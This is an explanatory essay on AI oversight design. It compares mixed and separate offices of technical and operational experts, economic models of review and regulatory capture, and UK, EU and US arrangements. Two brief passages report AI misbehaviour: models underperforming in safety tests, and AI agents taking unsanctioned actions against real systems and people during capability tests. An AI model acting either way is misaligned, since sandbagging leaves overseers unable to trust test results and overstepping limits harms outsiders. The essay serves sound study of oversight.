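# Should AI oversight bodies keep technical and operational expertise in separate hands?

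## The two kinds of expertise and the ways to arrange them

AI oversight means checking that AI systems are safe enough to release and stay safe in use. Governments do part of this work through regulators and public testing institutes, and AI companies do part through internal safety teams and outside reviewers. These bodies all need technical experts, who know how engineers build and test models, and operational experts, who know what happens once hospitals, police forces or members of the public use them. An oversight body can place both groups in one office, where they reach decisions together, or in separate offices that check each other. The choice matters because the body can reach the wrong conclusion even when each group is right about everything it sees.

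### Passing the test and failing in use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Users also dropped correct suggestions the model had made. The models' performance on exam questions and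 with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The size of the gap also depends on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. Medical students presumably know which symptoms to mention. It is impossible to tell from a laboratory score alone which of the two results a new deployment will resemble, and people who have watched the users are best placed to guess.

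The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, calls this problem the "evaluation gap". In one of its examples, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

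A record of trouble-free use can also mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to do something from its propensity to do it, because showing that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. Conversely, a year without incident may mean only that nobody asked the model to do anything dangerous and it never tried. Someone has to test the model deliberately to find out whether it could. Testing has limits too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models sometimes underperform in tests, so testers who find no risk have not shown that the risk is low.

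### What each group sees and what it misses

Technical expertise is knowledge of how a system is built and tested, and how it is liable to fail. Engineers, researchers and evaluators have it. Operational expertise is knowledge of how a system behaves in use, held by the people who deploy it, run it, work with it or handle its incidents.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a tool that reads medical scans. A radiologist can see that the tool's report on one patient is wrong. A developer looking at results across many patients can see drift, a slow decline in performance that isn't visible in any single report. Technical experts tend to miss what people do around the system, such as taking shortcuts, typing incomplete questions and routinely dismissing warnings. Operational experts tend to miss faults that are rare or visible only in aggregate,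 and capabilities that nobody has used yet. Their knowledge may also apply only to the setting they work in. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that with general-purpose models, findings from one operational setting carry over poorly to another because the task is no longer fixed.

The two groups may differ in outlook as much as in what they know. In *The Internal Structure of EPA Rulemaking*, the legal scholar McGarity (1991) drew on interviews with more than 50 current and former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and observed that each profession brought a worldview along with its facts. The agency's engineers, for example, saw each pound of pollutant removed as a benefit, whatever damage it would have done. Whoever staffs an AI oversight office is likewise choosing people's outlook as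 well as their knowledge.

"Technical" and "operational" are labels for roles, and one person can fill both. Operational knowledge is easy to overlook. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading national policies, lists only technical, legal and ethical expertise in its criterion for an oversight body's expertise.

### An invented example: the triage assistant

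In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent. The evaluators who tested the assistant know that it wrongly marks 2 in 100 urgent patients as non-urgent, and 10 in 100 among confused elderly patients, who cannot describe their symptoms well. They accepted these rates because a nurse reviews every recommendation, and nurses caught nine out of ten errors in their trials. That leaves 1 in 100 urgent patients missed, even in the worst group.

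The nurses know that they review every recommendation during the day but not after midnight. With two of them on shift and a long queue, they stop checking because the assistant is nearly always right. They also know that care homes send in most of their confused residents at night. But they have never seen the table of error rates, and the patients the assistant misjudges tend to deteriorate hours later, on a ward with different staff, so the tool looks excellent to the nurses at the triage desk.

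Together, the two sets of facts show that the evaluators' figure is wrong by a factor of ten at night, for exactly the patients who mostly come at night. Nobody has made a false statement. This is an interface fault, which shows only when someone combines knowledge of the design with knowledge of its use. The conditions behind it are ordinary. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring and come to over-trust automated advice, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting it quickly.

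Fixing the problem also takes both groups. Engineers could lower the assistant's threshold for marking patients as urgent after midnight, but only the nurses know how many extra urgent cases two people can handle at three in the morning.

The fault would have come to light if a nurse had told an evaluator, "we don't check at night". The nurses had no reason to think it mattered, and the evaluators had no reason to ask. The argument for putting both groups in one office is that people who work together make such remarks unprompted. But evaluators who spend their days with the nurses may come to share their comfort with the tool and stop worrying about the 10 in 100, which is the argument for keeping the groups apart.

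### Four arrangements

McGarity described four ways for an agency to bring several kinds of expert to one decision, and they fit AI oversight with one change. His cases are about writing regulations, so the mechanisms apply to testing and monitoring AI better than the results do.

The simplest arrangement is one office led by one kind of expert. It is quick and cheap, and when something goes wrong, everyone knows who made the decision. But nobody outside the office examines the work closely until late in the process. For a time in the 1970s, the EPA's lawyers ran pesticide cases this way, and the agency's own pesticide office learned of major actions from the newspaper.

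In a mixed office, both kinds of expert work in one unit and reach one decision. McGarity (2009), in *The team model*, calls such teams by far the most common structure in US federal regulatory agencies. Objections surface early, while changing course is still easy. But members feel pressure to agree, and the head of the agency may receive a single recommendation that leaves out disagreements the team has already bargained away. Mixing expertise may not slow the work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Organizing Agencies to Promulgate Rules* (2018) describes research by Christopher Carrigan and Russell Mills on more than 200 proposed US rules, in which rules involving a wider range of staff tended to take less time to produce. This finding doesn't show whether the rules were any better.

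Separate offices give each kind of expert their own unit, head and reporting line. In the advisory version, one office decides and consults the other. McGarity found this at the US Federal Aviation Administration, where engineers asked economists for help but kept the final say, even over the economic documents. The deciding office gets outside knowledge without losing control, but it can ignore advice it doesn't like. An adviser who speaks only when asked is also unlikely to uncover an interface fault. For example, the evaluators of the triage assistant might ask the nurses whether the screen is readable and never learn what happens at night.

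The remaining arrangement gives each separate office a veto, which is the power to stop a decision alone and not just a right to advise or object. A release then needs approval from both offices, so neither can safely ignore the other. But this causes delay, and the offices may be tempted to use delay as a bargaining tool. McGarity reported that even inside the EPA's teams, it was hard to tell whether a colleague asking for more time was worried about the decision or seeking concessions. Two vetoes also don't catch an interface fault by themselves, because evaluators and nurses could both approve the triage assistant in good faith, each group relying on the facts it had.

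His fourth model, the "adversarial" one, has two offices but no mutual veto. At the US road-safety agency, an office of engineers and an office of economists each prepared an analysis and attacked the other's, and the agency's head settled the remaining disputes. The method exposes technical errors because each office looks for faults in the other's calculations, but it also duplicates work and takes up the head's time. For interface faults, it looks more promising than requiring both offices to sign off, because each has to read what the other has written. Agencies can also mix these designs. McGarity (2009), in *A hybrid model*, describes an EPA procedure for 20 to 30 selected rules a year that combined features of the team and adversarial models.

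### Capture

An overseer with all the expertise it needs can still be captured, meaning that it comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, von Knebel distinguishes three forms of capture. Material capture works through money and careers, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a job in the industry. Cultural capture happens when regulators come to identify with the industry's staff, defer to their standing, or grow loyal after years of contact. Informational capture happens when the overseer depends on facts that the industry has selected, or receives more material than it can check.

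Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that it often happens through unequal expertise and control of the agenda, and that the economist George Stigler considered it a predictable outcome of regulation. Von Knebel borrows a distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which only makes regulation much worse than it could be.

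AI has features that make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and resources concentrated in few hands. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Hiring from industry narrows the information gap but carries some risk of capture, and the evidence on that risk is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire tougher regulators, and other evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year in office.

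Technical and operational experts are probably vulnerable to capture by different organizations. Evaluators may have worked at the AI companies, or hope to, and they need those companies' permission to study unreleased models. Operational experts may come from the hospital or police force that bought the system and would have to explain its withdrawal. Separate offices could keep one group's loyalties from spreading to the other. But separation could also make capture worse, because dividing a small staff produces two understaffed offices and, according to von Knebel, understaffed regulators rely more on industry. Economists have built formal models of when dividing an overseer is worthwhile.

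### Four other separations

Agencies have rarely separated technical from operational expertise and changed nothing else. Most of the evidence on divided oversight comes from four other divisions.

| Division | What it keeps apart | Where the two kinds of expert sit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety from promotion | The duty to protect the public and the duty to help the industry grow | Possibly both kinds on each side |
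| Testing from enforcement | Finding out what a system does and forcing its developer to act | Possibly both kinds on each side |
| Review before release from monitoring after it | Two periods in a system's life | Often technical before, operational after |
| Overseer from overseen | The checking body and the company or agency it checks | Both kinds on each side |

Testing and enforcement are already separate in much of AI oversight, because evaluation institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, usually cannot compel developers to do anything. Dividing oversight by time, into review before a system's release and monitoring after it, comes closest to dividing it by expertise. Pre-deployment review relies mostly on laboratory tests, while post-deployment monitoring, which includes investigating incidents, relies mostly on reports from users. The two divisions match only roughly, since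 statisticians can also monitor systems after release and nurses can also review them beforehand. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) makes a related distinction between overseers who can change a decision as it is made and those who correct it afterwards. Either kind of expert could do either job.

Laux also says that overseers fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives. Taking promotional duties away from a safety agency, or moving the overseer out of the company, mainly addresses bad incentives. Mixing or splitting kinds of expertise mainly affects competence, although giving each office a veto also affects incentives. An agency's becoming safer after it gave up its promotional duties is therefore little evidence about where to place its engineers.

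### Three questions for every case

To work out what we can learn from a case, it helps to ask what the arrangement separated, who could stop a decision, and what information passed between the separated parts.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies govern digital projects, including AI. The agencies kept their data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units separate from the teams that carried out projects. This arrangement is closer to separating overseers from the people they oversee than to separating technical from operational knowledge. The compliance units could veto a project. The units and teams shared information mainly at set points, such as a new stage of deployment, and some teams trimmed their plans before showing them to a unit they regarded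 as an opponent.

Officials who had worked in mixed steering teams reported more successful projects. This is weak evidence for mixed offices, because there were only six interviewees, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and a project that runs smoothly is not necessarily safe. Schmitz and colleagues want to move much of the oversight into the departments that use AI but keep some of it central, because a system may influence the judgement of staff who both work with it and oversee it.

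## What theory says about splitting an overseer

Economists have two sets of models relevant to dividing an overseer. In the first, reviewers are honest but make mistakes, and the problem is how to combine their judgements. In the second, reviewers respond to rewards, so how the overseer is divided affects how hard they look for evidence and whether a company can win them over. Economists developed these models with investment projects, monopolies and hazardous industries in mind, and none of them separates technical from operational expertise.

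### Two reviewers who make mistakes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) starts from the fact that reviewers sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. How an organisation connects its reviewers affects how many of these mistakes it makes. An oversight body with two people deciding which AI systems to release can require both to approve, which gives each a veto. Or it can let either approve, so that a developer turned down by one reviewer can try the other.

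Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, puts the comparison into a formula. Let p₁ be the chance that a reviewer passes a bad system and p₂ the chance that a reviewer rejects a good one. The share of good systems is v, a good system brings a gain of W, and a bad one causes a loss of V. If the reviewers err independently, both pass a bad system with probability p₁², while at least one passes it with probability p₁(2 − p₁). For a good system, the corresponding probabilities are (1 − p₂)² and 1 − p₂². Requiring both approvals is better when

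(1 − v)(1 − p₁)p₁V > v(1 − p₂)p₂W

The left side stands for the harm that the second veto prevents, and the right side for the benefits it blocks.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are good (v = 0.9), and each reviewer passes a fifth of the bad systems (p₁ = 0.2) and rejects a tenth of the good ones (p₂ = 0.1). If both must approve, 729 good systems and 4 bad ones get through. If either may approve, 891 good systems and 36 bad ones do. Requiring both approvals therefore blocks 162 more good systems and 32 more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad system does at least about five times as much harm as a good one does good. That is easily true of a model that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not of a tool that drafts letters.

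The answer depends on the share of systems that are bad. If half were bad, requiring both approvals would be worthwhile even if the loss were only 0.6 times the gain. Worse reviewers can weaken the case for a double veto. Doubling both error rates in the example raises the required loss from five times the gain to six, because two error-prone reviewers block so many good systems.

All this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the second reviewer would add nothing, and either rule would pass 810 good systems and 20 bad ones, as a single reviewer would. Partial overlap can also make a second reviewer much less useful. Suppose both reviewers rely on the same test results from the developer, so their errors on bad systems have a correlation of 0.5, but they reject good systems for unrelated reasons. The double veto still blocks 162 more good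 systems than a rule requiring only one approval, but it now stops only 16 more bad ones. It is then the better rule only if the loss from passing a bad system is more than about ten times the gain from passing a good one.

Reviews also take time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees, in which every member examines every project, with chains, in which the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. In the example, a chain reaches the same decisions as a two-person committee that must agree, but takes 1,830 reviews instead of 2,000. If reviews took no time, an organisation could get almost everything right by adding reviewers. Even three reviewers deciding by majority would pass about 875 good systems and 10 bad ones, better on both counts than one reviewer.

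Each reviewer in these models passes on only a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz justify this by arguing that people can't share everything they know. But the assumption rules out useful conversations, such as a nurse telling an evaluator that nobody checks the triage assistant's recommendations after midnight. It also makes the reviewers interchangeable, whereas an oversight body needs both technical and operational experts because they know different things.

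### When each office knows one field

An invented example shows what changes when reviewers specialise. Some faults lie within one field, such as a coding error an engineer can spot or a confusing screen a nurse can spot. Others, called interface faults, arise between fields. In this example, a mixed office misses 30% of each kind.

If the experts are instead split between two specialist offices that err independently, a fault is missed only when both offices miss it. If the office whose field contains the fault misses it 10% of the time and the other office misses it 80% of the time, together they miss 8% of such faults. With an interface fault, each office sees only half of the problem. If each misses it 70% of the time, together they miss 49%.

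If s is the share of faults that lie within one field, the specialist offices miss 0.08s + 0.49(1 − s) of all faults. They miss less than 30% when s is above 46%.

But this comparison favors separation because it sets two offices against one. With the same money, the agency could have two mixed offices. They would share training and habits, so their errors would overlap. If together they missed 20% of faults, specialist offices would do better only when more than 71% of faults lie within one field.

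| Faults within one field | One mixed office misses | Two mixed offices miss | Two specialist offices miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 29% |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 16% |

If the two mixed offices erred independently, they would miss only 9% of faults, and specialist offices would do better only if 98% of faults involved just one field. Much of the case for specialist offices therefore depends on mixed offices tending to make the same mistakes. It also depends on how much the specialists share with each other. If reading each other's reports cut their misses on interface faults from 49% to 30%, they would do better than two mixed offices with overlapping errors once 45% of faults involved just one field.

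The percentages are made up, and the example leaves out false alarms, which two offices with vetoes would produce more of. It also counts every fault as equally harmful. An agency that wanted to use this reasoning would need to estimate from its incident records what share of the harm came from interface faults. Without that estimate, it's hard to say which arrangement catches more.

### Why one investigator may stop early

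So far we have assumed that error rates are fixed. But Stephenson, in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, points out that officials' expertise depends partly on the institution they work in, because gathering evidence takes effort and they may have little reason to do it. He adds that an arrangement that uses evidence well can discourage people from collecting it.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to split the search for evidence between two people. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form that is easy to apply. A decision-maker has three options, which could be to tighten the limits on an AI system, loosen them, or leave them alone. Evidence of harm supports tightening, and evidence that the limits block useful work supports loosening. If an investigation turns up both, or neither, the limits stay as they are.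 The decision-maker can't prove how hard anyone searched or what they found, so can reward people only based on the resulting decision.

If one investigator is responsible for both searches, she will sometimes do better by skipping the second, whichever outcome the agency rewards more. Suppose she gets more credit for a change to the limits, in either direction, than for no change. If she first finds evidence of harm, finding evidence on the other side would cancel that discovery and lose her the credit, so she stops. The agency could instead give her more credit for leaving the limits alone. But then, if her first search finds nothing, she has no reason to begin the second, because a discovery would lead to a change.

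Two advocates avoid this problem because one gets credit if the limits tighten and the other if they loosen, so neither minds weakening the other's case. Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The limits tighten when the first advocate finds something and the second doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A reward worth about 4.2 units is then just enough to make up for the first advocate's effort, and the same holds for the second.

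Beniers and colleagues model a search that runs over two periods. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and may give up, unless the agency also rewards a draw. But if it rewards draws, the agency sometimes pays advocates who have done nothing, so it pays more than the search costs. Having the advocates search one after the other avoids some of this expense, because the agency can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. However, this makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

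Tirole (1993) had already used the idea in *The Internal Organization of Government* to explain why governments contain ministries that argue with each other. He also noted that public officials rarely get large bonuses, so their "rewards" are mostly career and reputation. *Partisan Advocates* later extended the model to let the decision-maker pay for the information itself as well as for the outcome. The decision-maker still does best by hiring advocates who already favour one side.

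The model is hard to apply to AI oversight because it divides people by the conclusion they are looking for, and technical and operational experts don't divide that way. In the triage example, the evaluators and the nurses are both looking for dangers, and a danger found by one group doesn't cancel a danger found by the other. The model supports having one side argue for a release and another argue against it, but it gives no reason to put engineers on one side and nurses on the other. Each side could just as well be a mixed team.

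### Making capture expensive

The other argument for splitting is that two overseers are harder for a company to capture than one. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort showed that dividing regulatory tasks can limit each regulator's freedom to do the company favours. Laffont and Mathieu Meleu give a version simple enough to follow with numbers. In their version, a monopoly hides how cheaply it can produce, but the hidden fact could equally be a flaw in an AI system.

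The company would lose money if the fact came out, so it is willing to pay a regulator who finds proof to keep quiet, perhaps with a future job. To prevent this, the government has to reward a regulator who discloses the proof by at least as much as silence is worth. Suppose silence is worth 100 to the regulator, and two independent sources of information each yield proof half the time. A single regulator with access to both finds proof 75% of the time and needs a reward of 100 each time, so the government pays 75 on average.

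If each source instead goes to a different regulator, one who finds proof doesn't know whether the other has found it too. Half the time the other has, so the truth will come out anyway and the company won't pay for silence. Silence is therefore worth only 50 on average, and a reward of 50 is enough to keep a regulator honest. Each regulator earns that reward half the time, so honesty now costs the government an average of 50 in total instead of 75, with the same two sources of information.

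*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) studies a division closer to the one between pre-deployment review and post-deployment monitoring. An inspector may check a company's safety work before any accident, and an investigator may examine it afterwards. If the inspector finds that the company has cut corners, the company can promise him a payment for hiding it. The difficulty of making a payment rises faster than its size, because larger payments are more likely to attract attention or need money the company can't easily move. The company would therefore prefer to pay a moderate amount whatever happens later.

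A company can promise an inspector the same bribe in every case if he is also the investigator. If someone else investigates, a successful investigation will expose the payment, so the company has to offer more in the remaining cases, and a larger share of the money is wasted. Suppose the company saves 100 by cutting corners, and a payment of b is worth b − b²/400 to the inspector. With one overseer, the company can offer 100 in every case, which is worth 75 to him. If a separate investigator would expose the deal a fifth of the time, the company can offer 125 the rest of the time. That is worth about 86 to him when he gets it and 69 on average, so the government can keep him honest for 69 instead of 75.

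The saving shrinks quickly when successful investigations are rare. If the investigator would expose the deal only once in a hundred cases, the government still has to offer 74.7. For AI systems that seldom cause visible accidents, this mechanism would save little unless the monitoring office also investigated near misses and minor complaints. If the difficulty of making a payment rose only in proportion to its size, there would be no saving at all.

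Hiriart and colleagues connect the model to two reforms. Canada's Department of Transport set the rules for airlines, licensed them, ran airports and investigated accidents until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to take over the investigations. The US Department of Energy did the opposite, giving a new office the enforcement work of two old ones, one of which had mainly handled compliance and the other investigations. The model gives a reason to doubt that merger. But it leaves out the most familiar reason for investigating accidents, to learn how to prevent the next one. In the model, if nobody could bribe the inspector, the government wouldn't investigate accidents at all, because the company would have nothing left to lose after an accident.

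Hiriart and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that inspectors might specialise in technical information, while investigators who come in later might specialise in testimony from the people involved. They leave that for future work, so even this paper doesn't test the division between technical and operational expertise.

### Offices that talk to each other

Both capture models assume that the two overseers don't collude, which Laffont calls the major weakness of this line of argument. If his two regulators can share what they know before deciding whether to stay silent, they can bargain with the company together, and the cost of keeping them honest rises from 50 back to 75. He also warns that overseers who supervise each other can each overlook the other's lapses in exchange. This is a concern for separate offices whose main job is to check one another.

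In a milder form of the problem, which Hiriart and colleagues analyse, the company buys off the investigator as well as the inspector. The government then has to reward the investigator too, and separation is still worthwhile only if early inspections are frequent and effective enough. They also mention an older argument by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that several officials, each demanding a separate bribe, can produce more bribery in total than one official would. A specialised office may also be easier to capture, a possibility Laffont includes in his model.

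Regulators need to be kept from comparing notes, but interface faults can be found only by comparing notes. In Laffont's model, the saving remains as long as each regulator has to decide whether to disclose before learning what the other has found. An agency could therefore ask each office to file its findings before the two meet to look for interface faults. Old colleagues could still talk privately, but a secret agreement would be harder to arrange.

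The models also assume that overseers have their own information, but they differ on how much of it should overlap. Reviewers catch more mistakes when their errors are as unrelated as possible. Capture is easier to prevent when regulators are likely to find the same things, because a regulator's silence is worth less if a colleague probably holds the same proof. In the numerical example, two regulators found proof together a quarter of the time. If they always found it together, and still found it 75% of the time, silence would be worth nothing and the government could stop paying for honesty. If they never found the same thing, splitting them would save nothing.

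This is an argument against relying on separate technical and operational offices to prevent capture. The less an engineer and a nurse know about each other's field, the more confident each can be that nobody else will notice what they withhold. Two offices that share some knowledge should therefore be safer from capture than two offices of pure specialists. If both offices depend on the developer for their information, they will make the same mistakes and the developer can withhold proof from both at once, so the split won't help correct errors or prevent capture.

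### The theoretical case for one office

In theory, splitting an overseer always needs a justification. Laffont explains that if a government is well-meaning and can write contracts covering every eventuality, a single centre can achieve anything that several regulators could. Everyone reports what they know to the centre, which designs rewards so that they report truthfully and then issues instructions. Separation can do better only by making up for a defect, such as corruptible regulators, communication that takes up resources or promises that the government can't keep.

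Several models show what a government loses by splitting an overseer when the problem that splitting would fix is small. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, compare having one regulator or two for a pair of monopolies whose products are substitutes, such as rail and motorway travel. With two regulators, each sets its company's output without allowing for the extra subsidy the other company will need as a result. Prices fall below cost, and taxpayers lose more than consumers gain. A single regulator accounts for the effects on both companies. Two regulators can do better, however, if the companies have private information about their costs and can cheaply lobby a single regulator together.

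Engineers and nurses can create similar problems for each other. An engineering office could meet its own target by lowering the triage assistant's threshold and leave the nurses to handle the extra alarms. A mixed office would have to decide how many extra alarms are acceptable.

Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, study two regulators of the same company. When the regulators don't fully coordinate, they monitor the company more but set it easier cost targets. Judging a divided system by its number of inspections can therefore be misleading, since inspections can increase while the demands on results fall. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, also finds that two regulators lead to less efficient production than one. He argues that governments have several anyway because they can't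 fully commit themselves in advance, and dividing power helps make up for that.

Divided responsibility can also leave nobody responsible. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, worries that when central banks and competition authorities take on climate goals alongside environment ministries, no agency is really answerable for those goals, and companies can't tell what each agency will require of them. He proposes giving each agency a clear mission. That could favour separate technical and operational offices, provided that their duties don't overlap. But neither office would then be responsible for interface faults, and some of the protection against capture that separation is supposed to provide would be lost, because in Laffont's model that protection comes from overlap.

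None of the models that favour splitting quantifies the cost of coordination, and Laffont says that whether better incentives make up for it is an empirical question. For developing countries where trained regulators are scarce, he recommends starting with fairly centralised regulation of technically demanding industries, building up expertise, and dividing the work later. He thinks separation would be especially valuable in developing countries, but recommends this delay because it is also harder to make separation work there. A new AI oversight body that can't yet hire enough engineers and experienced users for two offices is in much the same position.

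## How governments divide AI testing, monitoring and enforcement

Most governments that oversee advanced AI started by setting up small technical bodies to test models for dangerous abilities. They left the power to fine or restrict anyone with ministries and older regulators, which know the banks, courts and online platforms where people use AI. This arrangement resembles a separation of technical and operational expertise, but the two sides often have no regular way to share information, and the side that understands the models usually can't stop a release.

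### Who can act on a test result

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines jurisdictions that have to govern the most advanced AI models but host none of their developers. The sample includes the UK, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU, but not the United States or China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used AI models to find many of the passages, checked each one against the original text, and had outside experts verify the findings for every jurisdiction. When a completed search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. The dataset covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies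 and bills, which contain 382 relevant provisions and name 144 public bodies.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI. Ten of these bodies, in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK, are evaluation institutes without enforcement powers. The eleventh, the EU's AI Office, both tests and regulates AI. The rules on evaluation are also weak. Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law, 90 allow organisations to assess themselves, and most do not define what result counts as a pass.

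About half of the 144 public bodies have enforcement powers. But of the 31 that governments created specifically for AI, only four do, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. Most enforcement powers belong to bodies that already regulated something else, such as banks, elections or personal data.

These older regulators are the closest thing to an operational office. A bank supervisor already has a register of firms, regular contact with them and a channel for incident reports, so even its non-binding guidance on AI has influence. But its authority doesn't extend to the company that built the bank's model. Only four of the sector-specific provisions in the sample involve evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none is enforceable.

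The arrangement works worst for incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own for serious AI incidents. Where a duty exists, each company or agency reports on its own product or service, and no jurisdiction has given anyone the job of reading all the reports together. Suppose ten hospitals each noticed a few bad decisions by triage assistants built on the same model. Each might tell a health regulator, and each report might look like a local problem. The institute that had tested the model could recognise the pattern, but no one would have to send it the reports.

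Schwab and colleagues studied legal texts, which can understate an office's influence. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study also excluded defence and national security, where governments often don't publish the rules.

### Britain: testing by invitation

The UK's technical experts work at its AI Security Institute. They test what models can do, attack their safeguards, and measure "human uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person can already do. Uplift studies come closest to operational knowledge because they involve users, though in experiments rather than at work. The Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and publish the finding, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

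Regulators such as Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, have the operational expertise. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions, all in that Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The UK's testers can therefore find dangerous abilities and its regulators can punish harmful uses, but neither group can block a release.

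Testing a system also overlaps with using it more than this division allows for. In July 2026 the Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during its own capability tests, with nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Once a test can affect outsiders, the testers are running a live system, and they need colleagues who know how to contain an incident and whom to warn.

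### The EU: one office that can do both

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them by trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents to the Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. Developers don't need permission to release a model under the Act, so the Office's power to block one mostly takes effect after release. A developer may still reconsider a release if it expects to lose its European customers.

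Some of the Office's technical expertise comes from outside. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to risks from particular models. The Office has also sought contractors to help it assess five kinds of large-scale risk. The contractor for one of these, loss of control, is METR, a nonprofit that also tests models by agreement with their developers.

Most operational knowledge goes to national authorities, which supervise AI systems on the market, such as tools for screening job applicants, and receive reports of serious incidents involving them. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed this for a defined class of providers, which now report directly to the AI Office. The Office can compare what happened in use with what it knows about those providers' models, but for other providers this comparison depends on the Office and national authorities sharing information.

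The Office has the strongest formal powers of any evaluation body in the sample, but it may not have the staff to use them. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that it has too few resources for its mandate and that developers could therefore end up leading the implementation of the rules. That would be informational capture, even though the law gives the Office nearly everything it needs to resist it.

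### A designed check or a gap?

Separating testing from enforcement has two plausible benefits. Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and they might share less with a body that could fine them. Testers who can't impose penalties also have less reason to exaggerate their findings. In its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, the UK institute presents itself as a secondary check and leaves release decisions to developers, so its lack of enforcement power was at least partly deliberate.

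If governments had designed the separation as a check, we would expect them to require testers to send their findings to a second body with the power to act and a duty to respond. Schwab and colleagues found few such arrangements. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and none of the eleven evaluation bodies, including the AI Office, is assigned to watch for breaches of AI prohibitions.

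Twenty-three of the evaluation provisions create institutes, test programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to undergo a test. Governments have been building the ability to test AI before deciding what should follow from the results. Most of the ten institutes therefore seem to be separate from enforcement because the system is unfinished. A law could keep the institute purely technical, with no veto, and require a regulator to reply in public, within a set time, to each serious finding.

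### The American centre loses its director and its voice

The US evaluation body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, and its expertise is technical. It has no power to stop a release, and the federal reviews of new models described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) are voluntary.

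*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, found that the centre was struggling in November 2026. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

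Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre might soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Nothing in the AP's report shows that anyone altered a finding, and the centre gets $10 million a year, so more attention might help it. A draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop.

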